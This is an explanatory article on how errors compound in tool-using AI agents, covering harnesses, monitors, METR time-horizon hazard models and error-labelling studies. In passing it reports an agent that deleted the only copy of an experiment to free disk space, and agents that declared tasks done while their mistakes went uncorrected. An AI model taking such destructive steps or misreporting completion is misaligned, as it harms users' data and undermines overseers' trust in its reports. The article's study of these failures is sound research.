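# Compounding failures in tool-using AI agents and how to detect them

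## Tool-using agents and the terms for their failures

An AI agent is a large language model, a program that produces text, running in a loop. The model writes out its reasoning about the task, requests an action such as a database query or a shell command, reads the result, and repeats these steps until it reports that the task is done. A tool is any function the agent can call that reads or changes something outside the model. People now use agents to repair software, operate computers and analyse scientific data, often with nobody watching the individual actions. Each action builds on the results of earlier ones, so an early mistake can spoil most of what follows while the finished work still looks fine. Engineers call this a compounding failure.

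Agents now take on long tasks. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that work across hundreds of steps, and cites an estimate by Favaro and Clark that the length of task coding agents complete unsupervised is doubling roughly twice a year. At METR, which tests what AI models can do, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task it should complete half the time. Task length here is the time a human expert needs, not how long the agent itself runs.

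### The loop and the harness

Most agents follow a pattern called ReAct (Yao et al., 2023), which alternates written reasoning with actions and their results. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers on agent failures, describes ReAct as still the dominant design.

A run starts with an instruction, such as "build a report of third-quarter sales by region from the orders database". The model reads the instruction and the descriptions of its tools, then writes a thought, which is a few lines about what to do next. Then it writes a tool call, which names a tool and supplies the input, here a query in SQL, the standard database language. The query runs, and its result comes back as text, called the observation. The thought, call and observation are added to the end of the context, which is the text the model can read at a given step. The model then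 repeats the process with the longer context.

One round of thought, action and observation is a step, and the ordered record of a run's steps is its trajectory. Rahman and colleagues write a trajectory as τ = (s₁, …, s_T) and each step as s_t = (θ_t, a_t, o_t), where θ_t is the thought, a_t the action and o_t the observation. In the 2,518 real runs they studied, the average run took 28 steps on software repair, 33 on tasks in a computer terminal and 10 on bioinformatics analyses. The longest run took 200 steps.

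The model only produces text. The harness, the software around the model, handles the rest of the loop. Some papers call it a scaffold, and SWE-agent and OpenHands are two well-known examples. A harness picks the tool call out of the model's output, passes it to the tool and adds the result to the context, perhaps after shortening it. It determines which tools the model has, and it can hold a risky call until a person approves it. It also enforces limits on steps, time or money, and usually keeps the log.

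The harness also has to deal with the context window, the limit on how much text the model can read at once. When the history grows too long, many harnesses compact it by replacing it with a shorter version, usually a summary that the model writes. Any detail left out of the summary is unavailable to every later step unless the agent happens to look it up again.

### A sales report with a missing filter

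*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a database failure simple enough to illustrate most of the terms for agent failures. An agent builds a table early on and leaves out the condition `is_deleted = false`. Every later analysis reuses that table, so all the results are inflated.

Some background makes the case easier to follow. Many databases do not erase a cancelled order. They keep the row and set a column called `is_deleted` to true, so anyone who adds up sales has to filter those rows out. Suppose the quarter has 10,000 orders on file, 400 of them deleted, and that the deleted ones were worth about as much on average as the rest. Without the filter, total sales come out about 4% too high. The run might go like this:

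| Step | What the agent does | The step taken by itself | The data it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the columns of the orders table, `is_deleted` among them | Correct | Sound |
| 2 | Copies the quarter's orders into a new table, `q3_orders`, without the filter | Wrong | Sound |
| 3 | Adds up `q3_orders` by region | Correct | Corrupted |
| 4 | Ranks products by their sales in `q3_orders` | Correct | Corrupted |
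| 5 | Writes the report from the results of steps 3 and 4 | Correct | Corrupted |
| 6 | Saves the report and declares the task done | Correct | Corrupted |

Step 2 is the first mistake, the earliest step that was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time. Rahman and colleagues count a step as an error only if it commits the agent to something (a passive read does not), is wrong given what the agent knew then, and sends the task away from any path that could still solve it. Step 2 creates a table that everything else will use, and the agent had seen the `is_deleted` column one step earlier. If the column had been called `flag_7` and nothing the agent had read explained it, the same query would have given the same inflated total, but it would be hard to call it a mistake on the evidence. The third condition is awkward if taken literally, because Rahman and colleagues also allow a run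 to contain an error and still succeed. It has to mean something like "off course unless a later step corrects it".

Step 3 has the right columns and grouping, and a careful analyst who trusted `q3_orders` would have written the same query, but its output is wrong. The step therefore counts as correct if graded by itself and as wrong if its output is compared with the true figures. Rahman and colleagues grade each step by itself, scoring the agent's thought and action but not the observation. By that method the agent got five of six steps right, but only step 1 counts as correct if a step must also rest on sound data.

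Bad data can also lead the agent into new mistakes. Suppose that between steps 4 and 5, the agent compares its total with the finance department's dashboard and finds its own figure 4% higher. Without looking into the gap, it decides that the dashboard must be out of date and says so in a note in the report. This is a new misjudgement, but it would not have happened if the filter had been in place. The missing filter is a root mistake, and the note about the dashboard is a cascade mistake. If the agent had also labelled euros as dollars, that would be another root mistake, because it has nothing to do with the filter.

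People who read logs have to learn to trace visible failures back to their cause. Six researchers annotated failed runs for *CUADebug* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer through its screen, and were briefed on the difference between terminal symptoms and the earliest causal mistake. They also wrote down what the agent should have done differently at the step they picked, which is a useful way to check whether it is the right step. Step 2 can be corrected by adding the filter, but there is no comparable correction to the query in step 3.

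It is harder to decide which step was wrong when the bad data come from a tool. Suppose an agent calls a tool named `get_orders`, which returns both live and deleted orders and includes an `is_deleted` column in its output. In *SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of agents that carry out long searches for information, annotators marked the step that issued the call if the call itself was wrong, and otherwise the first step that misread or misused the result. By that rule, the call to `get_orders` is not an error, and annotators would mark the first step that adds up the rows and ignores the column.

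The dashboard comparison could also have led to a recovery, in which the agent completes the task despite an earlier mistake. The agent would have investigated the discrepancy, found the deleted orders, rebuilt `q3_orders`, rerun both queries and delivered a correct report. Rahman and colleagues score recovery by the final outcome, so an agent that rebuilt the table but forgot to rerun the product ranking would get no credit. If nobody had cancelled an order that quarter, the filter would have made no difference, and the run would count as recovered even though the agent had repaired nothing.

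Noticing a mistake is separate from recovering from it. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), another study of computer-use agents, annotators recorded the root-cause step and the step at which the agent first explicitly recognised its own failure. The latency is the difference between the two, so it cannot be measured for an agent that never recognises its failure. If the dashboard comparison is the new step 5, an agent that recognises the problem there has a latency of three steps.

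In the original six-step run, the agent never notices the error. Its last step is an ordinary save and a message that the report is ready. This is a silent failure, a failed run whose final step shows no sign that anything went wrong. Rahman and colleagues found that 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs they examined ended this way. The figure depends on how they grade steps, since a final step counts as correct even when everything it builds on is corrupted. But a hurried reader of a log is most likely to look at the final step.

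In about 43% of the failures in that study, problems built up gradually, with no single turning point like the missing filter. The idea of a first mistake doesn't fit those runs well.

### Tools, context, plan depth and steps

Agents that take on larger tasks usually also get more tools, read more text and follow more complicated plans. Because these changes happen together, it is easy to misidentify which one made an agent perform worse.

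How an agent can fail depends on how many tools it has and what they can do. The sales agent may query the wrong database if it has forty tools. If it has only a query tool and an email tool, it is less likely to choose the wrong one, but it can still send an inflated total to every regional manager before anyone checks it.

Context length is the amount of text the model has to work from. Suppose the original instruction included "leave out deleted orders", and thousands of lines of query output have since been added. Compaction may have removed the instruction from the context, or the instruction may still be there, word for word, and the agent ignores it when writing the query. Wang and colleagues treat these as two different kinds of failure, and a reader of the log can tell them apart by checking what text the model had when it wrote the query.

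Plan depth is how many dependent subgoals and decisions a task requires. A report that calculates regional totals, then growth rates from those totals, then a forecast from the growth rates is deeper than a report of three unrelated totals from separate tables, even if both reports take three queries. A missing filter in one of the unrelated totals affects only that number, while a missing filter in the regional totals carries into the growth rates and the forecast.

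Depth is separate from the number of steps an agent takes. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent that takes 50 actions on a simple task because it keeps failing at the same part is failing repeatedly at a short task, so they measure depth from the task rather than the run. If the sales agent retries a query 50 times against a database that is down, its trajectory is 50 steps long and its context is full of error messages, but its plan is no deeper. Conversely, an agent can pack several dependent calculations into one long query and complete a fairly deep plan in a single step.

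Albayaydh and colleagues provide some support for these distinctions. They sorted more than sixty error categories from earlier papers into six clusters, with tool-calling mistakes, planning failures and decline as context accumulates in separate clusters. They accept that another team might have drawn the boundaries differently. Sorting errors also cannot establish that their causes are separate, which would require changing one of these factors while holding the others constant.

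### Three points at which to catch a failure

Detection means judging whether a run went wrong, and localisation means identifying the step where it did. Which of these is possible depends largely on when someone examines the run and what evidence they have.

A check of the result comes after the run and uses only what the run produced. If the checker has the true sales total, the 4% excess is obvious. If the check only confirms that the report exists, covers every region and has regional figures that add up to the total, the report passes, because the inflated regional figures still add up to the inflated total. Even when the check fails the report, it detects the error without localising it. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of command-line coding agents, notes that the same final outcome can have very different causes. A total that is 4% too high could equally come from counting some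 orders twice or from using a date range a few days too long. A result check can also miss damage done during the run. One agent in the study by Rahman and colleagues freed disk space by deleting the only copy of a long-running experiment, and its run still counted as solved.

A review of the log covers the whole trajectory, including every call, every observation and any reasoning the model wrote down. The reviewer knows how the run ended and can compare the column list from step 1 with the query from step 2 to see what is missing, which makes localisation possible. This takes a great deal of reading, and scanning for text patterns is a poor substitute. When Rahman and colleagues audited their runs for unsafe actions, a simple pattern scan missed 77% of the ones they identified. Such a scan is also poorly suited to finding a missing filter, because the fault is a condition absent from the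 query. By the time anyone reads the log, the report may already have gone out.

A monitor during the run can step in before that. The monitor may be a person, a program or another model, and it works from the trajectory so far, plus the next call if the harness holds calls for approval. At step 2 the repair takes one line of SQL, but the mistake is hard to detect because the query is valid and runs without an error, and there is no inflated total or gap with the dashboard yet. To flag the query, the monitor needs the information that this database keeps its deleted orders, and if it receives the agent's calls without the observations, it may never have had the column list. Detection is even harder one step later, because the query now mentions only `q3_orders` and a monitor that examines each call by itself can't see the mistake.

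## Estimating how success falls as tasks get longer

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, regardless of what came before, and a single wrong step makes the task fail. Its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ, so the longest task it can complete at a success rate s is ln(s)/ln(p) steps. With p = 0.99, that is 69 steps at a 50% success rate, 22 steps at 80% and one step at 99%. With p = 0.999, it is 693 steps at 50%.

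People use this formula to argue for both pessimism and optimism about long tasks. An agent with 99% accuracy at each step would finish a 100-step task only 37% of the time and a 200-step task 13% of the time. But raising its accuracy from 99% to 99.9%, a gain small enough to miss on a short benchmark, would let it complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate. Pessimists and optimists can agree on this arithmetic and still disagree about how quickly p will approach 1.

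The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the agent never recovers from a mistake. Accuracy might fall during a run because later steps are harder, or because earlier mistakes in the context make new ones more likely, an effect researchers call self-conditioning. Recovery lets an agent complete longer tasks than the formula predicts. An agent that errs on 1% of its steps but corrects 90% of those errors performs like an agent with 99.9% accuracy, and gets through 693 steps instead of the 69 the formula gives.

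### Half-lives in human time

METR measures a task's length in human working time because the number of steps depends on how an agent divides up the work. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. Where it has no reliable measurement, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks. Each agent then attempts each task six times independently. METR fits a logistic curve to the success rates against the logarithm of human time, and the 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), which introduced the method, reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months for six years.

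Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that these curves could be explained by each agent having a roughly constant hazard, which is the chance of failing in the next minute of a task, given no failure so far. The success rate is then pⁿ again, with n counting minutes of human working time instead of steps, and the 50% horizon is a half-life. An agent with a one-hour half-life completes half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

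A constant hazard also fixes the ratio between horizons at different success rates. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR measured 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes. But he compared the curves only by eye, and he asked for a formal test.

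The human data fitted the constant-hazard model less well. People completed about half of the 90-minute tasks and more than 20% of the twelve-hour ones. Ord put the model's prediction for twelve hours at 6.25%, but his rule that doubling a task's length squares the success rate gives 0.4%. He suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that pooling people of different ability might have produced the slow decline.

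In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord abandoned the assumption of a constant hazard after another analyst fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. These curves have the form S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ), where S(t) is the success rate on tasks of length t and λ sets the scale. The hazard stays constant during a task if k = 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. The fitted k was significantly below 1 for every model and mostly around 0.6, compared with 0.37 for humans.

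The difference is largest far from the 50% horizon. On tasks four times as long as the horizon, a constant hazard gives 6% success and k = 0.6 gives 20%. On tasks shorter than the horizon, k = 0.6 gives the lower success rate, and its 80% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, compared with about a third under a constant hazard. A falling hazard would make compounding failures less worrying, because an agent that had survived the first hours of a task would become less and less likely to fail.

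### Easy and hard tasks in one curve

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that the Weibull fits cannot support that reading. A mix of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve even if no task's hazard ever changes. (Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.)

Suppose that half of the tasks at every length are easy, with a 90% chance of surviving each hour, and half are hard, with a 50% chance:

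| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Pooled success | Pooled survival of the last hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 25% | 53% | 76% |
| 3 hours | 73% | 12.5% | 43% | 81% |

As tasks get longer, hard tasks make up a shrinking share of the successes, so an analyst who has only the pooled success rates would wrongly conclude that agents become less likely to fail as they go. Easy tasks are half of all three-hour tasks but 85% of the completed ones.

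Zhao proved that whenever the slope β of METR's logistic curve is 1 or less, some mix of constant hazards reproduces the curve exactly, and so does some mix of rising hazards. This condition holds exactly when the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is almost exactly at this limit, with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Zhao also simulated tasks that each had a constant hazard but differed in difficulty, and a Weibull fit to the results gave k = 0.53, lower than the 0.6 that had changed Ord's mind.

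Repeated runs of the same task help show whether an agent fails at random or always fails on particular tasks. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of completing each task in one set, while in another set it always completes half the tasks and never completes the rest. Its expected score on a single run is 50% for both sets. If it must complete each task in two independent runs, its expected score falls to 25% on the first set but stays at 50% on the second.

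Real agents fall in between. On tasks near GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, METR found that the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If each run of a mixed task had a 50% chance of success, two runs of the same task would both succeed about 42% of the time, averaged over all the tasks.

Zhao uses this agreement between runs to estimate whether the hazard rises, falls or stays constant during a task. Two runs of a task face twice the total hazard of one run. If the hazard is constant, one run of a task twice as long also faces twice the total hazard, so the rate at which both runs succeed on one-hour tasks should match the rate at which a single run succeeds on two-hour tasks. The rates in the table do match, since 0.9² and 0.5² average to 53%. The matching task is less than twice as long if the hazard rises and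 more than twice as long if it falls, and in general it is 2^(1/k) times as long. The method requires that runs of the same task be independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks be the same at every length.

### When the start of a long task is harder

Comparing tasks of different lengths in this way also assumes that the first hour of a two-hour task is exactly as hard as a one-hour task on its own, which Zhao calls the prefix assumption. This could easily be false. For example, the sales agent might be more likely to forget the filter if its instruction also asked for growth rates and a forecast, even though copying the orders would be the same job.

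METR's results cannot show whether long tasks start out harder, because each task has only one length and METR scores only whether the agent completed it. Zhao proved that if lengthening a task never raises its success rate, the results can be identical whether or not long tasks start out harder, no matter how many times the runs are repeated. Telling the two cases apart requires running the same task at two lengths and checking whether the agent is still on course at a fixed point.

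Zhao did this in four preregistered experiments. Each problem is a chain of simple arithmetic. The model starts from a given number, multiplies it by the next entry in one list, adds the next entry in a second list, and repeats, reporting every result. The 24-step version of a problem is the first 24 steps of the 48-step version. Each experiment used 100 new problems, each run eight times at each length. Three experiments used Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and the fourth used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b at lengths of 48 and 96.

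In the pilot, 697 of 800 runs got the first 24 steps right when the task ended there, but only 573 of 800 did when it continued to step 48. The other experiments gave the same kind of result:

| Experiment | Lengths | Fall in accuracy on the shared first steps, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 15.5 | 10.7 to 20.1 |
| Replication, same sampling settings | 24 and 48 | 14.0 | 9.8 to 18.4 |
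| Replication, recommended settings | 24 and 48 | 12.8 | 8.3 to 17.6 |
| Breakdown of causes, Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 9.5 | 5.1 to 14.1 |
| Second model, gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 | 26.0 to 36.7 |

With the recommended settings, Qwen3-8B did equally well on the first six steps at both task lengths. On steps 19 to 24, it failed 1.8% of the time when the task ended at step 24 and 13.4% of the time when the task continued.

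Longer tasks also came with longer lists of numbers in the prompt, so Zhao measured the two effects separately. For Qwen3-8B, longer lists alone lowered success by 11.5 points, although they added only 144 tokens (the word fragments that models read). Asking for more steps from the same lists lowered it by 1.3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. A sentence that Zhao added to make the comparison possible seemed to help slightly. For gpt-oss-20b, longer lists lowered success by 16.9 points and asking for more steps lowered it by 11.4, though some of the 11.4-point drop came from runs that produced no readable answer.

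Mistakes spreading from one step to the next do not fully explain these losses. In another version of the task, Zhao wrote out every sum in full so that no step needed an earlier result. Accuracy on the first 24 sums still fell by 3.6 points when the task doubled in length.

The hazard rose within the long runs. If a problem's hazard is constant or falling, the chance of surviving 48 steps must be at least the square of the chance of surviving 24. In the pilot, it averaged 50 percentage points below that square, so at least some problems had a higher hazard in the second half. This comparison doesn't rely on a prefix assumption because both numbers come from the same runs. When Zhao gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a fresh task, starting from the correct 24th value, the failure rate returned to that of a short task. An overseer can do the same only with a checked intermediate result to restart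 from.

These results all come from two modest models doing arithmetic without tools. They show that the prefix assumption can fail, but not how often it fails for agents doing real work.

Zhao then applied the repeated-run method to two releases of METR's public data, an older one with 170 tasks and a newer one with 228. Across 626 combinations of model and analysis settings, no 95% interval was entirely within the range for a falling hazard, and several were entirely within the range for a rising one. In the older release, all five models with horizons above 100 minutes had intervals entirely in the rising range, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches to avoid shared glitches. In the newer release, nine of ten such models did in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao kept only the tasks with measured human times. These intervals are evidence of a rising hazard only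 if the prefix assumption holds, and in the arithmetic experiments it failed in a way that makes a hazard appear to rise. The case for a falling hazard has therefore lost its main support, but it is still unclear from METR's data whether the hazard rises.

### A claim of faster-than-exponential decay

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) argue that reliability falls even faster than pⁿ. They tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. They grouped the tasks by how long a human was estimated to need: up to 5 minutes, 5 to 30 minutes, 30 minutes to 2 hours, and over 2 hours. Each model attempted each task three times in a plain ReAct harness and three times in one with a scratchpad for notes, for a total of 23,392 completed runs.

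One study defines a reliability decay curve as the share of tasks that a model completes in every one of several repeated runs, plotted against task length. It also gives partial credit for completed subtasks. Averaged over the models in the plain harness, single-run success fell from 76.3% on the shortest tasks to 59.8%, 50.5% and 52.1% in the three longer groups. Partial credit fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight tool calls, while software tasks that take a person the same time need 15 to 25.

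The variance amplification factor that Khanal and colleagues report is less informative than it appears. It divides the variance of success on long tasks by the variance on short ones. The four best models had the highest values, which Khanal and colleagues call a signature of capability. But the variance of a success-or-failure outcome with success rate p is p(1 − p), so the pass rates alone nearly determine the ratio. Qwen3 32B passed 72.7% of shorter tasks and 48.8% of longer ones. The formula gives a ratio of 1.26 for those rates, which matches the reported value.

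The other measure, the meltdown onset point, is supposed to detect when an agent's behaviour collapses. It flags a run when the variety of tools in a window of five calls rises above a threshold, which the paper sets at a level that requires at least four different tools. The measure would therefore miss an agent stuck calling the same tool repeatedly, and it might flag one that is switching between tools competently. The paper reports that the best models melt down most, in up to 19% of the longest tasks, but the flags had not yet been checked against hand-labelled meltdowns.

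As evidence of faster-than-exponential decay, they report that the fall from short to medium tasks is already steeper than pⁿ predicts for most models, and they work through two cases. They treat long tasks as four times the length of short ones, so a model's success on long tasks should be its success on short tasks to the fourth power. For Qwen3 30B the prediction is 33.0% and the observed rate was 22.2%. For Mistral Nemo they use medium tasks, with a factor of two, and find 12.1% where the formula gives 28.6%. Applying the factor of four to all ten models gives a different picture:

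| Model | Short tasks | Predicted for long tasks | Observed on long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 74.5% | 84.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9% | 77.7% | 78.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 77.7% | 81.8% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 81.1% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.8% | 42.6% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.7% | 29.5% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 31.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 33.0% | 22.2% |
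| Mistral Nemo | 53.5% | 8.2% | 12.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% | 0.4% | 2.0% |

Eight of the ten models, including Mistral Nemo, did better than predicted. Most of the gaps could be due to chance. For example, Qwen3 30B's true success rate on short tasks could plausibly be as low as 67%, which would make its predicted rate 0.67⁴, or 20%. Only Mistral 24B's gap is clearly too large to be chance, and it goes against the claim. The claim does hold for six of the ten models on medium tasks, so the results are mixed.

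Zhao's objection applies here too, because a power of the pooled success rate is the wrong baseline when tasks differ in difficulty. In the earlier mix of easy and hard tasks, 70% success at one hour would predict 0.7³, or 34%, at three hours, but the true figure is 43% even though every hazard is constant. Mixing pushes success above the prediction, so the eight models that scored above it could still have constant or even rising hazards. Results below the prediction need another explanation, which can be that longer tasks have harder steps. For example, one of the short software tasks is to fix a single indexing error, while one of the long ones is to add login tokens to four parts of a web application, and there is no reason to expect their steps to be equally hard.

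Khanal and colleagues attribute the faster-than-exponential decay in success to positively correlated errors, meaning that an agent that has failed one step is more likely to fail others. But for a given failure rate per step, such correlation raises the chance of a perfect run. If two steps each fail 10% of the time, both succeed 81% of the time when the failures are independent and 90% of the time when they always coincide. A rising hazard, meaning a chance of failure that grows with each step completed without error, would instead produce faster-than-exponential decay.

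The early failures they cite as further support fit the prefix problem better. The share of GLM-4.5 Air's runs that ended before completing the first subtask rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest, and DeepSeek V3's share rose from 2% to 11%. They treat this as a sign of correlated errors, but errors have had little time to compound that early in a run. Long tasks may be harder from the start, although this comparison is much looser than Zhao's because the short and long tasks have different first subtasks.

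They also recommend splitting long tasks into short ones and restarting the agent for each. They estimate that this would raise DeepSeek V3's success rate on the longest tasks from 79.8% to 92.9%, its rate on short tasks. That would be right if only one piece had to succeed. If a task has four pieces that must all succeed, the success rate is 0.929⁴, or 74.5%, which is worse than not splitting it. Splitting helps if someone checks each piece and has the agent redo the bad ones.

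### METR's latest figures and what they leave out

The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, roughly twice as fast as in the original study.

The exact numbers are less certain than the trend. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its task suite to 228 tasks, but it had measured human times for only five of the 31 that took eight hours or more. It later warned that measurements above 16 hours on that suite were unreliable. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

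*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human completion times contained a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people.

The same proportional increase in time horizon can reflect different gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that task difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then rises steadily. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

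People overseeing an agent usually need a success rate far above 50%, where the choice of curve matters most. For a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, a constant hazard puts the 99% horizon at about 23 minutes, while a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 puts it at less than a minute and a half. Ord calls the 99% horizons deeply uncertain because several curves fit the available data about equally well in the middle but diverge at very high and very low success rates. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

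METR's tasks are also cleaner than most work because they are self-contained and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that agents do substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. The time horizon also does not cover long batches of separate jobs. METR would count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, so the horizon does not indicate the chance that all 1,000 answers are right.

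A horizon also doesn't measure how an agent fails, since it depends only on whether each run succeeded. Two agents with the same 27-hour horizon could need very different supervision. One might stop with an error message in the first hour of its failed runs, while the other hands in a finished sales report that still includes the deleted orders.

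## Tracing how one mistake leads to the next

To find out whether one mistake leads to others, someone has to mark the wrong steps in each run. Rahman and colleagues did this for their 2,518 runs. Of these, 1,851 are terminal tasks from Terminal-Bench, 565 are software repairs from SWE-bench, and 102 are bioinformatics analyses from BixBench. They call the terminal runs "computer use", although these agents never look at a screen or move a mouse. Terminal runs make up 74% of the total, so any figure that pools the three domains mostly describes terminal work.

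Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect), was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step it was. For software and computer use, Rahman and colleagues also took labels for every step from existing collections of logs and checked them. A language model then sorted 6,967 mistakes into 78 types in ten families and labeled each as a root or a cascade mistake. A second model's labels matched the first's reasonably well on family (0.66) and on root versus cascade (0.64) but not on exact type (0.30), so only the broader groupings are reasonably reliable.

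### After the first mistake

About 1,120 runs contained a marked mistake. In 69.5% of them the agent never recovered, in 38.5% it never acknowledged the mistake in its reasoning, and in 72.6% it kept acting or declared the task done without correcting anything. Rahman and colleagues call the combination of all three the failure signature, but only 13.7% of the runs had it. If the three were independent, about 19% would (0.695 × 0.385 × 0.726). They probably coincide less often than that because the software agents, which overlook their mistakes most often, usually solve the task anyway.

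These figures leave out the 588 failed runs (43% of all failed runs) without a single turning point. The annotators marked no step in these runs as wrong, so the labels don't show whether the run declined gradually, the annotators missed a mistake, or sound work failed an overly strict test. These runs also raise the share of silent failures, because their last step counts as correct.

The most common mistakes are often consequences of something else:

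| Family of mistakes | Share of all mistakes | Share that are root mistakes | Root mistakes, approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions, such as invalid or repeated commands | 45.1% | 35% | 1,100 |
| Planning and strategy | 24.0% | 46% | 770 |
| Reasoning | 10.8% | 69% | 520 |
| Tools and environment, such as missing setup | 6.9% | 75% | 360 |
| Memory and context | 1.2% | 74% | 60 |
| The other five families | 12.0% | 42% | 350 |

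Rahman and colleagues conclude that reasoning and planning start failures, while faulty actions are mostly symptoms. The data on first mistakes partly support this: reasoning and planning account for 46% of first mistakes but 35% of all mistakes, while actions account for 24% of first mistakes but 45% of all mistakes. Still, faulty actions are so common that they also account for more root mistakes than any other family. Dismissing every invalid command as a symptom would therefore miss about a third of root mistakes.

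Root mistakes make up 58% of all mistakes in the first third of a run, 46% in the middle third and 39% in the last. Agents may still make as many root mistakes late in a run as early on, because the total number of mistakes rises from one third to the next. If the last third had one and a half times as many mistakes as the first, both would have about the same number of root mistakes.

### A two-state model of wrong steps

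The step labels allow a simple model in which each step is either correct or wrong, and the chance of a wrong step depends only on the step before it. In software engineering, Rahman and colleagues measured this chance as 3.0% after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In computer use, they measured 5.3% and 58.1%. A wrong step is therefore about 13 times as likely after a wrong step as after a correct one in software engineering, and about 11 times as likely in computer use.

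A run is clean only if every step is correct. If *a* is the chance of an error after a correct step, and the first step carries the same risk, the chance of a clean run of *n* steps is (1 − *a*)ⁿ. That is 0.97²⁸, or 43%, for an average software run of 28 steps, and 0.947³³, or 17%, for an average computer-use run of 33 steps.

Each wrong step leads to another with probability *b*, so a streak of errors lasts exactly *k* steps with probability *b*ᵏ⁻¹(1 − *b*). Its average length is 1/(1 − *b*), which is 1.7 steps in software and 2.4 in computer use.

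The errors come in short streaks, so more runs are error-free than if the errors were scattered at random. About 4.3% of all software steps and 10.9% of all computer-use steps were wrong. At those rates, randomly scattered errors would leave only 29% of average-length software runs and 2% of computer-use runs error-free.

The model's most serious omission is corrupted state. It counts the missing filter in the sales report as a streak of one wrong step followed by a full return to normal, but the report is still wrong. Lasting errors like this are probably why computer-use agents failed 81% of the runs with a marked mistake, even though the average streak is only 2.4 steps. The model also weights all mistakes equally and assumes all tasks are equally difficult.

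An experiment in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) isolates the effect of corrupted state. Qwen3-8B processed a ledger one record at a time and had to number each record. Without interference, it made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then changed one of the model's own answers, around step 100, to a number ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting correctly from the wrong number and never fixed the error, so every later number was also ten too high.

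In a second set of 20 runs, Serval placed the true count before each new message, and the model returned to the correct numbering within two steps every time. But a count is about the simplest state an agent can track, and the reminder was exact. Exact reminders would be of little use in a task such as calculating a sales total, because an overseer who already knew the correct total would not need the agent.

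### Whether one wrong step causes the next

The jump from 3.0% to 40.4% could arise because some runs are harder than others, even if errors don't cause further errors. Suppose that in 12% of software runs the task is beyond the agent, which gets each step wrong 40% of the time whatever came before, and that the other 88% of runs never go wrong. Pooled over all the runs, a step is then wrong 3% of the time after a correct step and 40% of the time after a wrong one, which matches the measured rates to the nearest percent.

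The two explanations predict very different numbers of clean runs, so the labels give some indication of how much each contributes:

| Share of runs with no wrong step | Software | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Two-state model, every run of average length | 43% | 17% |
| Two-state model, run lengths vary widely | 54% | 36% |
| Mix of hopeless and flawless runs | 88% | 81% |
| Observed | 54% | 55% |

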